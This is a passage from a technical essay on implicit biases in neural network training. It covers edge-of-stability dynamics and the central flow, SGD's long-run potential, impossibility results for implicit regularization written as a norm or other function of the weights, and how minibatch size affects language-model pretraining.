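The central-flow paper calls this "an automatic negative feedback mechanism" that keeps the sharpness small. All three terms are parts of the gradient of the stated loss. The algorithm still only descends L, but it computes the gradient on the walls of the valley instead of on the floor.

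### The central flow

Individual bounces are hard to predict, particularly when the weights bounce in several directions at once. Cohen and colleagues therefore average over the bounces to find the path the weights follow on average, which they call the central flow.

When the weights bounce in one direction, the average of x is zero, so the second term of the gradient disappears. The average of x² is not zero. If we call it σ², the variance of the oscillation, the centre moves according to

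dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where one unit of time is one training step. To find σ², we can work out how fast the sharpness changes along this path:

dS/dt = −η∇L·∇S − ½ησ²|∇S|²

The first term is the rise that ordinary descent would cause, and the second is the reduction from bouncing. Real runs stay near 2/η, so Cohen and colleagues require the two to cancel, which leaves only one possible value:

σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|²

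In the two-weight example, the sharpness on the valley floor is y, so ∇S has length 1 and points along the valley, where the slope of the loss is −0.01. The formula gives σ² = 0.02, so σ is about 0.14, the value at which y stopped changing.

Putting σ² back into the equation for the path gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L·∇S/|∇S|²)∇S]

The second term removes exactly the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow on the stated loss, confined to the region where sharpness is at most 2/η. When sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the path follows ordinary gradient flow. σ² is also zero when sharpness equals 2/η but ordinary gradient flow would lower it, so the path moves back below the limit.

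With two weights, removing that part leaves no movement along the valley, but with more weights, training can continue along the boundary. Berthier gives an example with three weights in which the valley floor is a plane and the valley gets sharper with distance from a central point. At η = 0.3, the permitted region is a disc with a radius of about 3.67. The loss falls steadily in one direction, so the weights move that way until they reach the edge of the disc and then slide along it.

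The learning rate therefore determines where training can go as well as how fast it gets there. On the floor of the two-weight valley, the loss is −0.01y, which has no minimum. Gradient flow would go down the valley forever, but gradient descent stops near y = 6.67 with η = 0.3 and near y = 10 with η = 0.2. Here large steps stop the stated loss from falling further. In a network that can fit every example exactly, large steps need not keep the loss from reaching its minimum, as long as at least one exact fit is flat enough.

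Bouncing also raises the measured loss, by σ²/η on average. In the two-weight example this is about 0.067, which happens to cancel all the progress down the valley from y = 0. As with minibatch jitter, lowering the learning rate near the end of training can remove much of this excess. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss at the centre of the bouncing never rises along the central flow, even when the measured loss does.

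### Comparing the flow with real runs

Gradient descent on the Vision Transformer stayed close to the central flow for thousands of steps, while ordinary gradient flow moved steadily away from both. A second direction reached the limit around step 3,600, and a third did so later. The general version of the theory replaces σ² with a matrix that describes the bouncing in all these directions, and it correctly predicted the average bounce size in each.

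The team repeated the comparison with several other kinds of network, including convolutional networks, which are common for images, and transformers that sorted short lists of numbers. The central flow generally predicted the weights, the network's outputs and the smoothed loss curve well. It was less accurate at very large learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, and in networks whose units switch on abruptly at zero. The networks and datasets had to be small because calculating the flow takes a lot of computation.

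Cohen and colleagues also tested Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, which penalises large gradients, on a convolutional network with η = 0.01. Before the sharpness reached 200, gradient flow on the modified loss was closer to the real run than gradient flow on L, but the latter was already close. At the edge of stability, both went badly wrong while the central flow stayed accurate. In these runs, most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow came from the bouncing, which the modified loss leaves out. (The runs used full batches without momentum, so they did not test the penalty on minibatch noise.)

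This result suggests another explanation for the experiments in which researchers added a gradient penalty by hand and got better networks. The penalty makes steep regions steeper, so gradient descent becomes unstable at a lower sharpness. If the penalty is (τ/4)|∇L|², the limit falls from 2/η to

(√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ

With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, this is about 78 instead of 200, and the sharpness in a test run leveled off near 78. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Smith and colleagues, the best penalty was eight times the learning rate of 2⁻⁹. The formula would lower the limit on sharpness there from 1,024 to about 304, although it was derived for full batches and the experiment used minibatches. The added penalty may have improved the network by tightening this limit, in which case the improvement is weaker evidence that the same penalty is at work in ordinary training.

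### Does the limit follow from the equations?

The derivation of the central flow assumes that sharpness stays at or below 2/η because it does in real runs, so the derivation can't explain why the limit holds. Damian and colleagues' work on self-stabilization partly explains this. They prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path along which sharpness never exceeds 2/η when only one direction is unstable.

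Berthier looks for a setting in which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. The loss is a steep valley plus a gentle slope along it, with the slope scaled by a small number ε (0.01 in the two-weight example). As ε shrinks, three processes separate in timescale. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the bounces grow and shrink in cycles that take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Averaging over the two faster processes gives the central flow.

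The argument is not rigorous, because it matches terms of the same size in an expansion without proving that the expansion converges or bounding the error. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with "strong supporting evidence". The results also assume that the path stays within the permitted region in the limit.

That assumption can fail. If we remove the −0.01x term from the loss, the valley floor no longer pushes the weight sideways, and x shrinks almost to zero before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The sharpness then goes well past that limit, because the feedback needs a small disturbance to start it in time and there is almost no bounce left to grow. In Berthier's simulation of this case, with ε = 0.03, the bounce eventually grew, but by then the correction was so large that training diverged.

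Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, proposes a model that does not impose the limit. It has three equations. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of a bounce, the direction of the bounce turns towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the size of the bounce changes according to

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

Each training step here takes a time η. The limit now emerges from the interaction between the equations. When S is above 2/η, x grows, and the larger bounce moves the centre towards flatter regions.

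The third equation also shows that the bounce acts as an integral controller. Dividing both sides by x shows that the logarithm of x changes at the rate S − 2/η. The size of the bounce therefore depends on the accumulated difference between the sharpness and 2/η, much as the throttle in a car with integral control depends on the accumulated error in speed. If the bounce neither dies out nor grows forever, that difference must average zero, so the sharpness must average 2/η. Unlike a throttle, however, the bounce can push in only one direction. It can lower the sharpness but not raise it, and it has almost no effect when it is very small.

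The bounce also takes time to grow, so the sharpness overshoots before the correction arrives. Edge Flow reproduces the overshoot and the fading oscillations that follow, which the central flow averages away. It suggests that a larger initial bounce would start the correction sooner. In Marion's simulations of Edge Flow for a small network, starting with a larger bounce reduced the overshoot and the accompanying spike in the loss. Marion compared Edge Flow with gradient descent on four kinds of network, but only with full batches and small subsets of CIFAR-10.

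### Minibatches

With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss usually stays below 2/η, and the smaller the batches, the further below it stays. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, attribute the gap to gradient noise. The noise keeps knocking the weights up the valley walls, so the bounces can be large enough to stop the sharpness rising even when it is below 2/η. For one unstable direction, they estimate the gap as

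η|∇S|²s²/(4a)

Here s² is the variance of the gradient noise in the sharpest direction, and a is −∇L·∇S, which measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the slope across the two-weight valley, the gap is 0.3 × 0.01/0.04 = 0.075, and the sharpness should settle near 6.59 instead of 6.67. Doubling the batch size halves both s² and the gap. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees with measurements on image classifiers.

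In minibatch training, the quantity that reaches 2/η may instead be Batch Sharpness, the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient. Liao and colleagues credit Andreyev and Beneventano with finding that Batch Sharpness levels off at this value. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that oscillation alone does not show that training has reached the limit, because gradient noise can also make the loss oscillate.

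The limit also depends on the optimiser. For full-batch gradient descent with heavy-ball momentum, it is (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 when η = 0.01 and β = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpness levelled off at the value this formula gives. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a correction factor that extends the limit to a wider range of optimisers. There is no central flow for minibatch training yet. According to the paper that introduced central flows, it isn't clear whether SGD bounces around any single smooth path.

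### Is 2/η a goal?

Full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability passes both of Nagel's tests. It is persistent because the sharpness returns to 2/η after a disturbance, and plastic because networks with different designs and initial weights all reach that value. An observer who knew only how the sharpness behaved might conclude that 2/η was the goal.

However, the returns from above and below have different causes. If we move y from 6.67 down to 5 in the two-weight example, it climbs back at 0.003 per step, taking about 560 steps. It climbs because the stated loss decreases as y increases, not because of the feedback loop. If we replace −0.01y with +0.01y in the loss, y falls from 6.67 and nothing brings it back. The loop sets an upper limit on the sharpness, which stays near that limit only while descending the loss pushes it up.

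An experiment by Cohen and Kaur's team shows the same thing in a real network. They trained it at η = 2/200 until the sharpness hovered around 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at 300. With small enough steps, the sharpness never reaches the limit of 2/η, and nothing pulls it up to that value.

A mechanism that acts in only one direction can still have a goal, though. We say a thermostat is set to 65°F even if it controls only a furnace, which can warm a house but can't cool it, so on a hot day the temperature rises above 65°F and stays there. In winter, heat leaking out through the walls pulls the temperature down towards the set point, as progressive sharpening pushes the sharpness up towards 2/η.

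The learning rate η works like a dial that sets the sharpness limit, 2/η. At a sharpness of 150, the bounces shrink when η = 0.01 but grow when η = 0.02, because the limit falls from 200 to 100. Glasersfeld used this kind of dependence on an internal setting to distinguish a thermostat from a compass needle. Yet a training program doesn't store 2/η or compare anything with it. Like the steam engine's governor, it corrects a quantity without calculating an error. Engineers built the governor to control speed, but they choose a learning rate to make training fast and stable, and did so long before anyone had described the edge of stability.

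The 2021 paper describes gradient descent at the edge of stability as constantly "trying" to increase the sharpness and constantly being restrained from doing so. The quotation marks are in the original, and they are needed because the same run could just as well be described as trying to keep the sharpness down. Sharpness rises and falls as a side effect of following the gradient of L, and neither aim is written into the program.

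Damian and colleagues compare the feedback between sharpness and bouncing to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, with sharpness as the prey and bouncing as the predator. When rabbits are plentiful, foxes multiply and eat more of them, until too few rabbits are left to feed the foxes. The foxes then decline and the rabbits recover. This feedback limits the number of rabbits, even though no fox or rabbit is aiming at a particular number.

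Someone who thinks negative feedback is enough for a goal could accept that training has a second goal, which is to keep the sharpness at or below 2/η. Nagel's followers don't require a designer to have intended it. Even Bedau's requirement that a goal benefit someone might be satisfied, since this limit on sharpness stops training from diverging. But "goal" then means little more than "regulated quantity", and knowing that training uses feedback tells us very little about what it is for. A narrower definition could require a stored target that the process compares with its results, which would include the correct answers in a training set but exclude 2/η.

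## Can the optimiser's bias always be written as a second objective?

Several of the biases described so far can be written as a specific objective. GRPO maximises something close to an arcsine, an evolution strategy minimises the loss averaged over its noise, and gradient descent with small steps follows a modified loss. If every bias worked this way, we could always explain where training ends up with a second objective.

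Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*, give a method that seems to guarantee that the optimiser's bias can always be written as a second objective. If SGD runs for so long that its starting point no longer matters, the weights will visit some settings more often than others. The method defines an objective that is lowest at the settings they visit most.

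### An objective from long-run behaviour

Chaudhari and Soatto replace the separate steps of SGD with continuous random motion, which they describe by a stochastic differential equation:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T D(w)) dW, with T = η/(2B)

The first term is ordinary gradient flow. In the second, dW is a small random kick, independent of all earlier kicks, and D is the covariance of single-example gradients, which determines how strong the noise is in each direction. One SGD step corresponds to a time η. Physicists use the same kind of equation for a particle in a warm liquid, so T acts as a temperature, which rises with the learning rate and falls with the minibatch size B.

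After a long time, the probability of finding the weights near w settles to a fixed density, ρ(w). The potential is then

Φ(w) = −T ln ρ(w)

Similarly, a physicist could work out the pull of gravity from how quickly the air thins with height. For one weight with the loss ½cw² and a constant noise variance D, the density is a bell curve centred on the minimum and Φ = L/D, so the recipe recovers the stated loss up to a constant factor.

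With two weights, points with the same loss may have different potentials. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²) and the noise variance is 4 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. The potential is then w₁²/8 + w₂²/2. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same loss, but the potential is four times as high at (0, 1), because the noise in w₂ is weaker and the weights reach that point less often.

The potential can also have its lowest point at a different weight from the loss. In the earlier problem with two conflicting examples, the slopes are 3(w − 1) and w + 1, so the noise variance is (w − 2)², which shrinks as w rises towards 2. With independently drawn examples, the average weight is still 0.5, but the stochastic differential equation makes the most likely weight (1 + 2η)/(2 + η), which is 0.571 at η = 0.1. The weight spends more time where the noise is weaker, and a longer tail on the other side keeps the average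 at 0.5.

Chaudhari and Soatto prove that the potential equals the stated loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions and at all settings of the weights. They then measured the noise in small image classifiers with about 20,000 weights each. The rank of its covariance, which is the number of independent directions in which the noise moves the weights, was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, or roughly 60 to 400. This pattern hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end. The noise was therefore not equally strong in all directions, so the potential in these networks can't be the stated loss.

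### Motion that lowers no objective

Even the potential leaves out part of the motion. Take the loss ½w₁² + (3/2)w₂², with noise variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of 1 between the two weights. The potential works out as

Φ = ⅔(w₁² − w₁w₂ + w₂²)

At (1, 0), the gradient of L moves the weights at a velocity of (−1, 0), straight towards the minimum. We can split this velocity into (−⅔, ⅔), which lowers Φ, and (−⅓, −⅔), which follows a contour of Φ and so leaves it unchanged. Around the minimum, the second component forms clockwise loops, so it does not descend Φ or any other objective, even though the full velocity is the negative gradient of L.

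Unequal noise causes circulation only if it is also out of line with the curvature, though Chaudhari and Soatto treat the inequality alone as enough. The example with variances of 4 and 1 has no circulating component, because its loss curves equally in all directions. Near an ordinary minimum, any circulation is only a statistical tendency. In the clockwise example, the weights circle clockwise somewhat more often than anticlockwise, but each weight wanders away and drifts back with no regular rhythm.

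To look for loops in a real network, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a very small one on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They ran it for 100,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved the weights after each one. The changes from one epoch to the next had a distinct slow component, whereas random jitter alone would have contained slow and fast motion equally. The weights also stayed correlated over very long gaps. Chaudhari and Soatto interpreted this as periodic motion, although the spectrum had no sharp peak at any one frequency, which they attributed to the circulating force being nonlinear. Slow drift along a nearly flat valley would also produce low frequencies and long correlations, so the experiment is good evidence against pure jitter but weak evidence for closed loops.

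They also construct an example with two weights in which the potential has valleys at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They report that the weights cycle around the saddle between the valleys when the circulating component is strong. The noise in this example is equal in both directions, so by their own theorem the potential would equal the loss and there would be no circulation if the force were the gradient of a loss. They instead use a rotating force that is not the gradient of any loss, so the example illustrates what circulation could do in principle rather than something SGD does.

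The theory also depends on several assumptions:

- There is a single long-run distribution, whatever the starting weights. The earlier model whose zero-error settings form a line breaks this condition.
- The circulating component is divergence-free, meaning that it carries the weights around without bunching them together or spreading them out. Chaudhari and Soatto take this condition from thermodynamics. It is what keeps the circulation on the contours of Φ.
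- The program draws examples with replacement, so that each minibatch is independent of the last. Drawing a minibatch without repeats only lowers T, by a factor of 1 − B/N for N examples. Shuffling the whole dataset changes more, as it did in the two-example problem, because the noise largely cancels over each pass.

Chaudhari and Soatto also acknowledge that engineers usually train for only a few epochs. They expect the distribution to settle quickly when minibatches are small or learning rates are large, but a real run may stop before the distribution settles.

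### Describing a run after it has happened

If all these assumptions hold, the recipe always works, which makes it a poor explanation. Any process with a long-run distribution has a potential of this kind. Suppose a bus goes round a ring road and waits longest at the railway station. The negative logarithm of the time it spends at each place is then lowest at the station, but the bus isn't minimising anything, and you can't tell from this "objective" which way round it goes.

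Chaudhari and Soatto also prove that, as the distribution of the weights settles, the average of Φ minus T times the entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) falls steadily to its minimum. Statisticians call fitting a distribution in this way variational inference, which explains the paper's title. This result sounds more like optimisation, but apart from a constant, the falling quantity is T times a standard measure of how far the current distribution is from the final one. That measure never rises for any random process whose next move depends only on its present state. The same theorem therefore applies to the bus if it leaves each stop at random, regardless of how long it has already waited.

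Vardi and Shamir (2020), in a footnote to *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, give the extreme case of a function of the weights and the dataset that is 0 at whatever weights training returned and 1 everywhere else. Training always minimises this function by definition, so we learn nothing from it.

An effective objective explains something when a researcher can specify it in advance and use it to predict runs not used to choose it. Arditi and colleagues did this by using the variance of the label noise to calculate how far each layer would stretch its input. The central flow also passed such a test, although it describes a path and not just a function to minimise.

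The potential could in principle also pass the test. Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that it depends on the network and the data but not on the learning rate or the minibatch size. If so, we could measure it in one run and predict the long-run distribution at another learning rate. This works for a quadratic loss with constant noise but fails in the two-example problem, where the potential's lowest point moves from 0.571 to 0.507 when η falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

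### Biases that are not the minimising of a norm

A stricter approach is to choose a type of function in advance and check whether any function of that type can account for the bias. Many researchers hoped that the minimum-norm result for linear models would also hold for neural networks, perhaps with a different norm (a norm is a measure of overall size that doubles when every entry doubles).

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, tested this hope on a table of two rows and two columns. The training data give three of the four entries, and the program has to fill in the top left one, x:

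| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any value of x fits the data. Every norm favours an x within some limited range, and the most common norms favour x = 0. The program writes the table as a product of two or more matrices and trains those matrices instead of adjusting the four entries directly. This product is a simple linear network.

The determinant of the table is the top left entry, x, times the bottom right entry, minus the product of the other two. With very small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant never changes sign. Suppose it starts positive, as it does for half of all random starts. As training fits the data, the two entries that should be 1 approach 1, and the bottom right entry approaches 0, so the determinant can stay positive only if x grows. When the bottom right entry reaches 0.01, x must be above about 100.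 As the loss goes to zero, x goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the table.

Razin and Cohen suggest that training favours low rank instead, meaning few independent rows. If the rows are (100, 1) and (1, 0.01), the second is a hundredth of the first, so the rank is 1. Every table that fits the data exactly has rank 2, but as x grows during training, the table gets closer to rank 1, and its effective rank, a smooth version of rank, falls towards its minimum. Razin and Cohen found a similar tendency in experiments on a type of nonlinear network.

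This rules out norms as the second objective, but effective rank could still be one, since we can also write it down in advance. The theorem applies only to initialisations with a positive determinant.

### A bias that no function of the weights can capture

Vardi and Shamir prove something stronger about an even simpler model. It is a single rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. The unit has three weights, and the training set has three examples:

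| Inputs | Correct output |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The experimenter chooses the constant γ. The first two examples require w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. With those weights, any w₃ ≤ 0 fits the third example, because the weighted sum is then not positive and the output is zero.

From a start at zero, gradient flow first raises w₂ above zero. If γ is positive, the unit then gives a positive output for the third example, and the correction pushes w₃ down. Later w₂ falls towards −1 and the unit switches off for that example, so w₃ stops where it is:

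| γ | Final w₃ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

Suppose some function R of the weights explained these choices, so that gradient flow always ended at the zero-error setting with the lowest R. All four final settings fit all four datasets, so each would need to have the lowest R of the four, which means R would have to be equal at all of them. Rotating or rescaling the inputs and outputs produces the same kind of tie elsewhere in the space of weights. Vardi and Shamir link these ties together to prove that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so it cannot explain why gradient flow ends at one zero-error setting rather than another.

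The problem comes from the flat part of the ReLU. If a unit's output always rises with its sum, gradient flow ends at the zero-error setting closest to where it started, as in linear regression. This is still roughly true for the ReLU. Vardi and Shamir show that gradient flow never moves further from any zero-error setting than it was at the start, so it ends at most twice as far from its starting point as the closest such setting. In the example above, the final weights are less than 0.1% larger overall than the smallest ones that fit, so "training finds small weights" is an excellent description, though not an exact one.

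They extend the result to a network with one hidden ReLU, though that argument relies partly on simulations. In that network, a function of the weights can express only a preference for the two layers to have equal size, the same kind of balance as a² = b² in the earlier network with two weights in series.

Vardi and Shamir leave open whether a simple function of the weights and the data together could work. Some ReLU networks have an exact second objective. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2023) studies very wide networks with a random first layer, where gradient descent trains only the last layer. It finds that training without any penalty has the same effect as explicitly penalising irregular functions. The output of such a network is linear in the weights being trained, so the flat part of the ReLU can't interrupt training as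 it did with γ.

### Corrections that are not a slope

These impossibility results all concern gradient flow, so none of them involves step size or noise. Finite steps create a separate obstacle when two networks train against each other. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network makes fake pictures and the other tries to detect them. Each network has its own loss, which depends on both sets of weights.

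Suppose the first player adjusts a and b to reduce bt, while the second adjusts t to reduce at. In one step of gradient descent, b falls by ηt and t falls by ηa. On the smooth path, t falls while b moves, so b ends up η²a/2 higher than after the actual step. To match the actual step, the first player's modified loss would need an extra slope of ηa/2 with respect to b and none with respect to a. No function has those slopes, because a function whose slope with respect to a is zero everywhere doesn't depend on a, so its slope with respect to b can't depend on a either.

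Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, find a way around this by writing a new modified loss for every step. In our example, the extra term is ηa₀b/2, where a₀ is the value of a at the start of the step and counts as a constant. This has the right slopes, but only until the next step, which needs a different function. (If the players' losses are equal, or exactly opposite, a fixed modified loss does exist.)

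Ordinary SGD has the same difficulty if we follow the minibatches in the order they came. Rosca and Deisenroth can write a modified loss for several such steps only by including the weights from before the first one. Smith and colleagues obtained a fixed function by averaging over all possible orders. Rosca and Deisenroth's loss describes a particular run more accurately, and it shows that successive minibatches interact through how well their gradients align. But it is a poor candidate for the goal of training. We can find a loss that fits any single step, since a linear function with the right slope will do, so a loss that changes with every step is close to being just a record of the steps.

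### Recovering a penalty from trained weights

These results rule out a single recipe for all cases, but useful second objectives may still exist in some. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding them. If the trained weights minimise L + R for some penalty R, the slopes of R at those weights must exactly cancel the slopes of L. A researcher can therefore calculate the slopes of L, choose a family of penalties and solve for the coefficients.

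Early stopping shows how an optimiser's bias can be written as a second objective. On the earlier loss (w − 3)², starting at w = 0 with η = 0.1, each step reduces the distance to 3 by a fifth, so after five steps w is 2.02. Adding the penalty λw² with λ = 0.487 moves the minimum of the loss to the same point. This match alone only redescribes the result, because some λ will fit any weight between 0 and 3. But the same λ also works when the correct answer changes from 3 to 7. Five steps then take w to 4.71, which is also the minimum of (w − 7)² + 0.487w², so the penalty found in one run correctly predicts another. The value of λ depends on when training stops, and after ten steps it would be 0.120.

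Rudoler and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on linear regression with ten weights. Existing theory predicts a penalty with 55 separate coefficients, but one trained model gives only ten equations. So they trained ten models on the same inputs with different answers, stopped them all at the same step, and recovered the whole predicted penalty.

Rudoler and colleagues also fitted a simpler penalty, with one coefficient per weight, to a single model. It disagreed with the theory, yet retraining with it and without early stopping gave exactly the original weights. This success is much less impressive, because one coefficient per weight is always enough to cancel the slopes as long as no weight is zero. The coefficients would also generally differ for another set of answers. They acknowledge that a fitted penalty may "rationalize or reproduce the trained weights" without being the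 true one.

Two further tests compared the method with known answers. When the researchers trained a ReLU network with two kinds of explicit penalty on the size of its weights, the method recovered penalties of intermediate strength quite accurately. Very weak penalties had too little effect to detect, and very strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the two kinds looked the same. The method also recovered the coefficient in Barrett and Dherin's modified loss from the training steps of digit classifiers. That formula existed beforehand, as a good test requires, but it follows mathematically when steps are small, so the agreement is better evidence for the method than for the formula.

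The hardest test was dropout, a technique that switches off hidden units at random during training. In linear models, dropout acts much like a penalty on squared weights. Rudoler and colleagues fitted such a penalty, with a single coefficient, to 480 digit classifiers, and it accounted for only a small part of the slopes. They then took ten networks that had trained with dropout and retrained them from the same initial weights in two other ways:

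| Training | Median accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout and no penalty | 97.86% |
| Fitted penalty instead of dropout | 97.85% |

The fitted penalty worked no better than using no penalty. All the networks classified every training picture correctly, so the benefit of dropout appeared only on new pictures, and the penalty failed to reproduce it in any of the ten networks. A penalty with more coefficients might succeed, but it would also be more likely to match any one network by luck, so it would need to be tested on networks not used to fit it.

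## How much do these effects matter when large language models are trained?

Most of the networks in these tests were small image classifiers trained on the same pictures many times. In pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the model is trained on most of its text about once, and engineers use AdamW or Muon instead of plain SGD. AdamW is Adam plus weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Muon is a newer optimiser that adjusts whole tables of weights at a time.

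A training algorithm can change the weights' path, the resting point where they would settle, or the learned function, meaning the outputs the model gives for new inputs. One change doesn't imply the others. Momentum changes a weight's path down a parabola but not where it settles. The network with two weights in series can rest at a = 2 and b = 0.5 or at a = b = 1 and compute the same function. The path is especially important for language models because engineers usually stop training long before the weights settle. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) explains that they would get a better result by using the same computation to train a larger model on less text.

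### One pass through the data

A model trained repeatedly on the same examples can often fit them all in many different ways, and gradient noise influences which of these solutions it reaches. In single-pass training, every minibatch is new, so the model's average error on a minibatch is an estimate of its error on new text, and reducing the training loss means predicting new text better. Implicit regularization is therefore less important.

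In the earlier problem with two conflicting examples, shuffling shifted SGD's average weight, but independent draws did not. That shift also disappears when the supply of text is so large that one minibatch is almost no help in predicting the next, because the draws are then nearly independent. Other effects of noise could persist, since no model can predict every word of its training text and so the noise never vanishes.

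Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared the two kinds of training on three tasks:

| Network | Single pass | Many passes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of those pictures |
| ConvNext-T (images) | ImageNet, approximated by 10 passes with random crops and flips | 128,000 of its pictures |
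| GPT-2-small (text, 124 million weights) | C4, a large collection of web text | about 100 million tokens of it |

When training made many passes over the training data, large minibatches lowered the loss faster at first but then stopped improving, and small ones often ended with a lower loss on new data. When training made only a single pass, larger minibatches consistently did better after the same number of steps.

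Noise might have sent the single-pass runs to a worse region of the loss landscape, or it might only have slowed them down. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with 64 sequences of text per minibatch for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then reduced the noise by switching to 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a model that had used 512 from the start, shifted by some number of steps. Switching from 512 to 64 instead raised the loss immediately, and the curve then followed that of a noisy run. ResNet-18 behaved similarly on CIFAR-5m.

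Two models with the same loss can still make different predictions, so the researchers also measured the total variation distance between models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If one model gives "sofa", "mat" and "moon" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and another gives 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, the distance is 0.035. Soon after the switch to larger minibatches, the distance between the once-noisy model and a low-noise model with the same loss was no greater than the distance between two low-noise models with different random seeds.

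In these runs, noise mainly slowed training and had no detectable effect on the learned function once the noise was reduced. The weights may still have differed, because a network can swap two hidden units without changing its outputs. An average over ordinary test data could also miss differences that appear only on unusual inputs. The modified loss's penalty on minibatch gradients also applies to a single pass over the data, so the result suggests that the penalty had little practical effect, not that its derivation is wrong.

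Regularization can still help when data never repeat. In one of the single-pass runs on CIFAR-5m, a little explicit weight decay lowered the loss on new pictures.

### Very small minibatches

A step with 512 sequences uses eight times as much text as a step with 64. When Vyas and colleagues counted training examples instead of steps on CIFAR-5m, the larger minibatches did worse. Counting examples is closer to the choice engineers face, because they pay for computation.

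Marek and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, using minibatches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned four optimisers separately at each minibatch size. All four, including plain SGD, did best with the smallest minibatches, and their results differed more as minibatch size increased.

They then trained a model with 1.3 billion weights. With one sequence per step, SGD without momentum did as well as AdamW with 512 sequences per step, and Adam did better than both. However, they used published settings for AdamW because tuning it would have taken too much compute. On a model with 124 million weights, where they tuned the learning rate for every optimiser, Adam with one sequence per step only matched AdamW with 512, and SGD did slightly worse.

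Some earlier researchers had found that very small minibatches made language models worse. Marek and colleagues repeated one of those experiments and traced the problem to β₂, which sets how quickly old gradients fade from Adam's running average of squared gradients. With β₂ = 0.95 and 512 sequences per step, a gradient's contribution halves in about 13.5 steps, or 6,900 sequences. With one sequence per step, it halves after only 13.5 sequences, so the number Adam divides by is much noisier. Raising β₂ to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999, restores the half-life of 6,900 sequences. In the repeat, this kind of adjustment made minibatches of 16 and 32 work as well as those of 128 and 256.

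Small minibatches can make more progress per token than large ones, but less per step. Both are effects on the path training takes through the weights, and neither requires noise to favour better solutions. Training on one sequence at a time makes 512 corrections with the text that a minibatch of 512 sequences uses for one, and each correction is based on a slope at the latest weights. Large minibatches need larger steps to keep up, so the optimiser has to rely on each slope further from the weights where it was accurate.

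The claim about noise has little independent replication. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) states that small minibatches lose their implicit advantage when a model sees each token at most once, but cites Vyas and colleagues for this.

Newer work shows that batch size can also change which optimiser reaches the lowest loss, though the differences are small. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers, tuning each one at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with 128,000 to 1 million tokens per step, by up to 0.012. With 2 million, it came third, 0.021 behind Shampoo.

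Dang and colleagues also increased the batch size 16-fold partway through a run with Muon, which left the loss higher than in a run that kept the small batches. They then used small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, by an approximate measure of curvature, and large-batch updates in the rest. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap in loss over the next 8% of training, while doing the same with 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. So the few sharp directions that dominate training at the edge of stability also matter disproportionately here. The experiment measured the loss soon after the switch, so it provides evidence about the path of training but not about the final model.

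### Training without minibatch noise

Noise does help when a model sees the same data many times, but something else might do the same job. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 training pictures for every step. They then added changes one after another until its accuracy matched SGD's:

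| Training | Steps | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with 128 pictures per step | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer and with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, plus gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, plus a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

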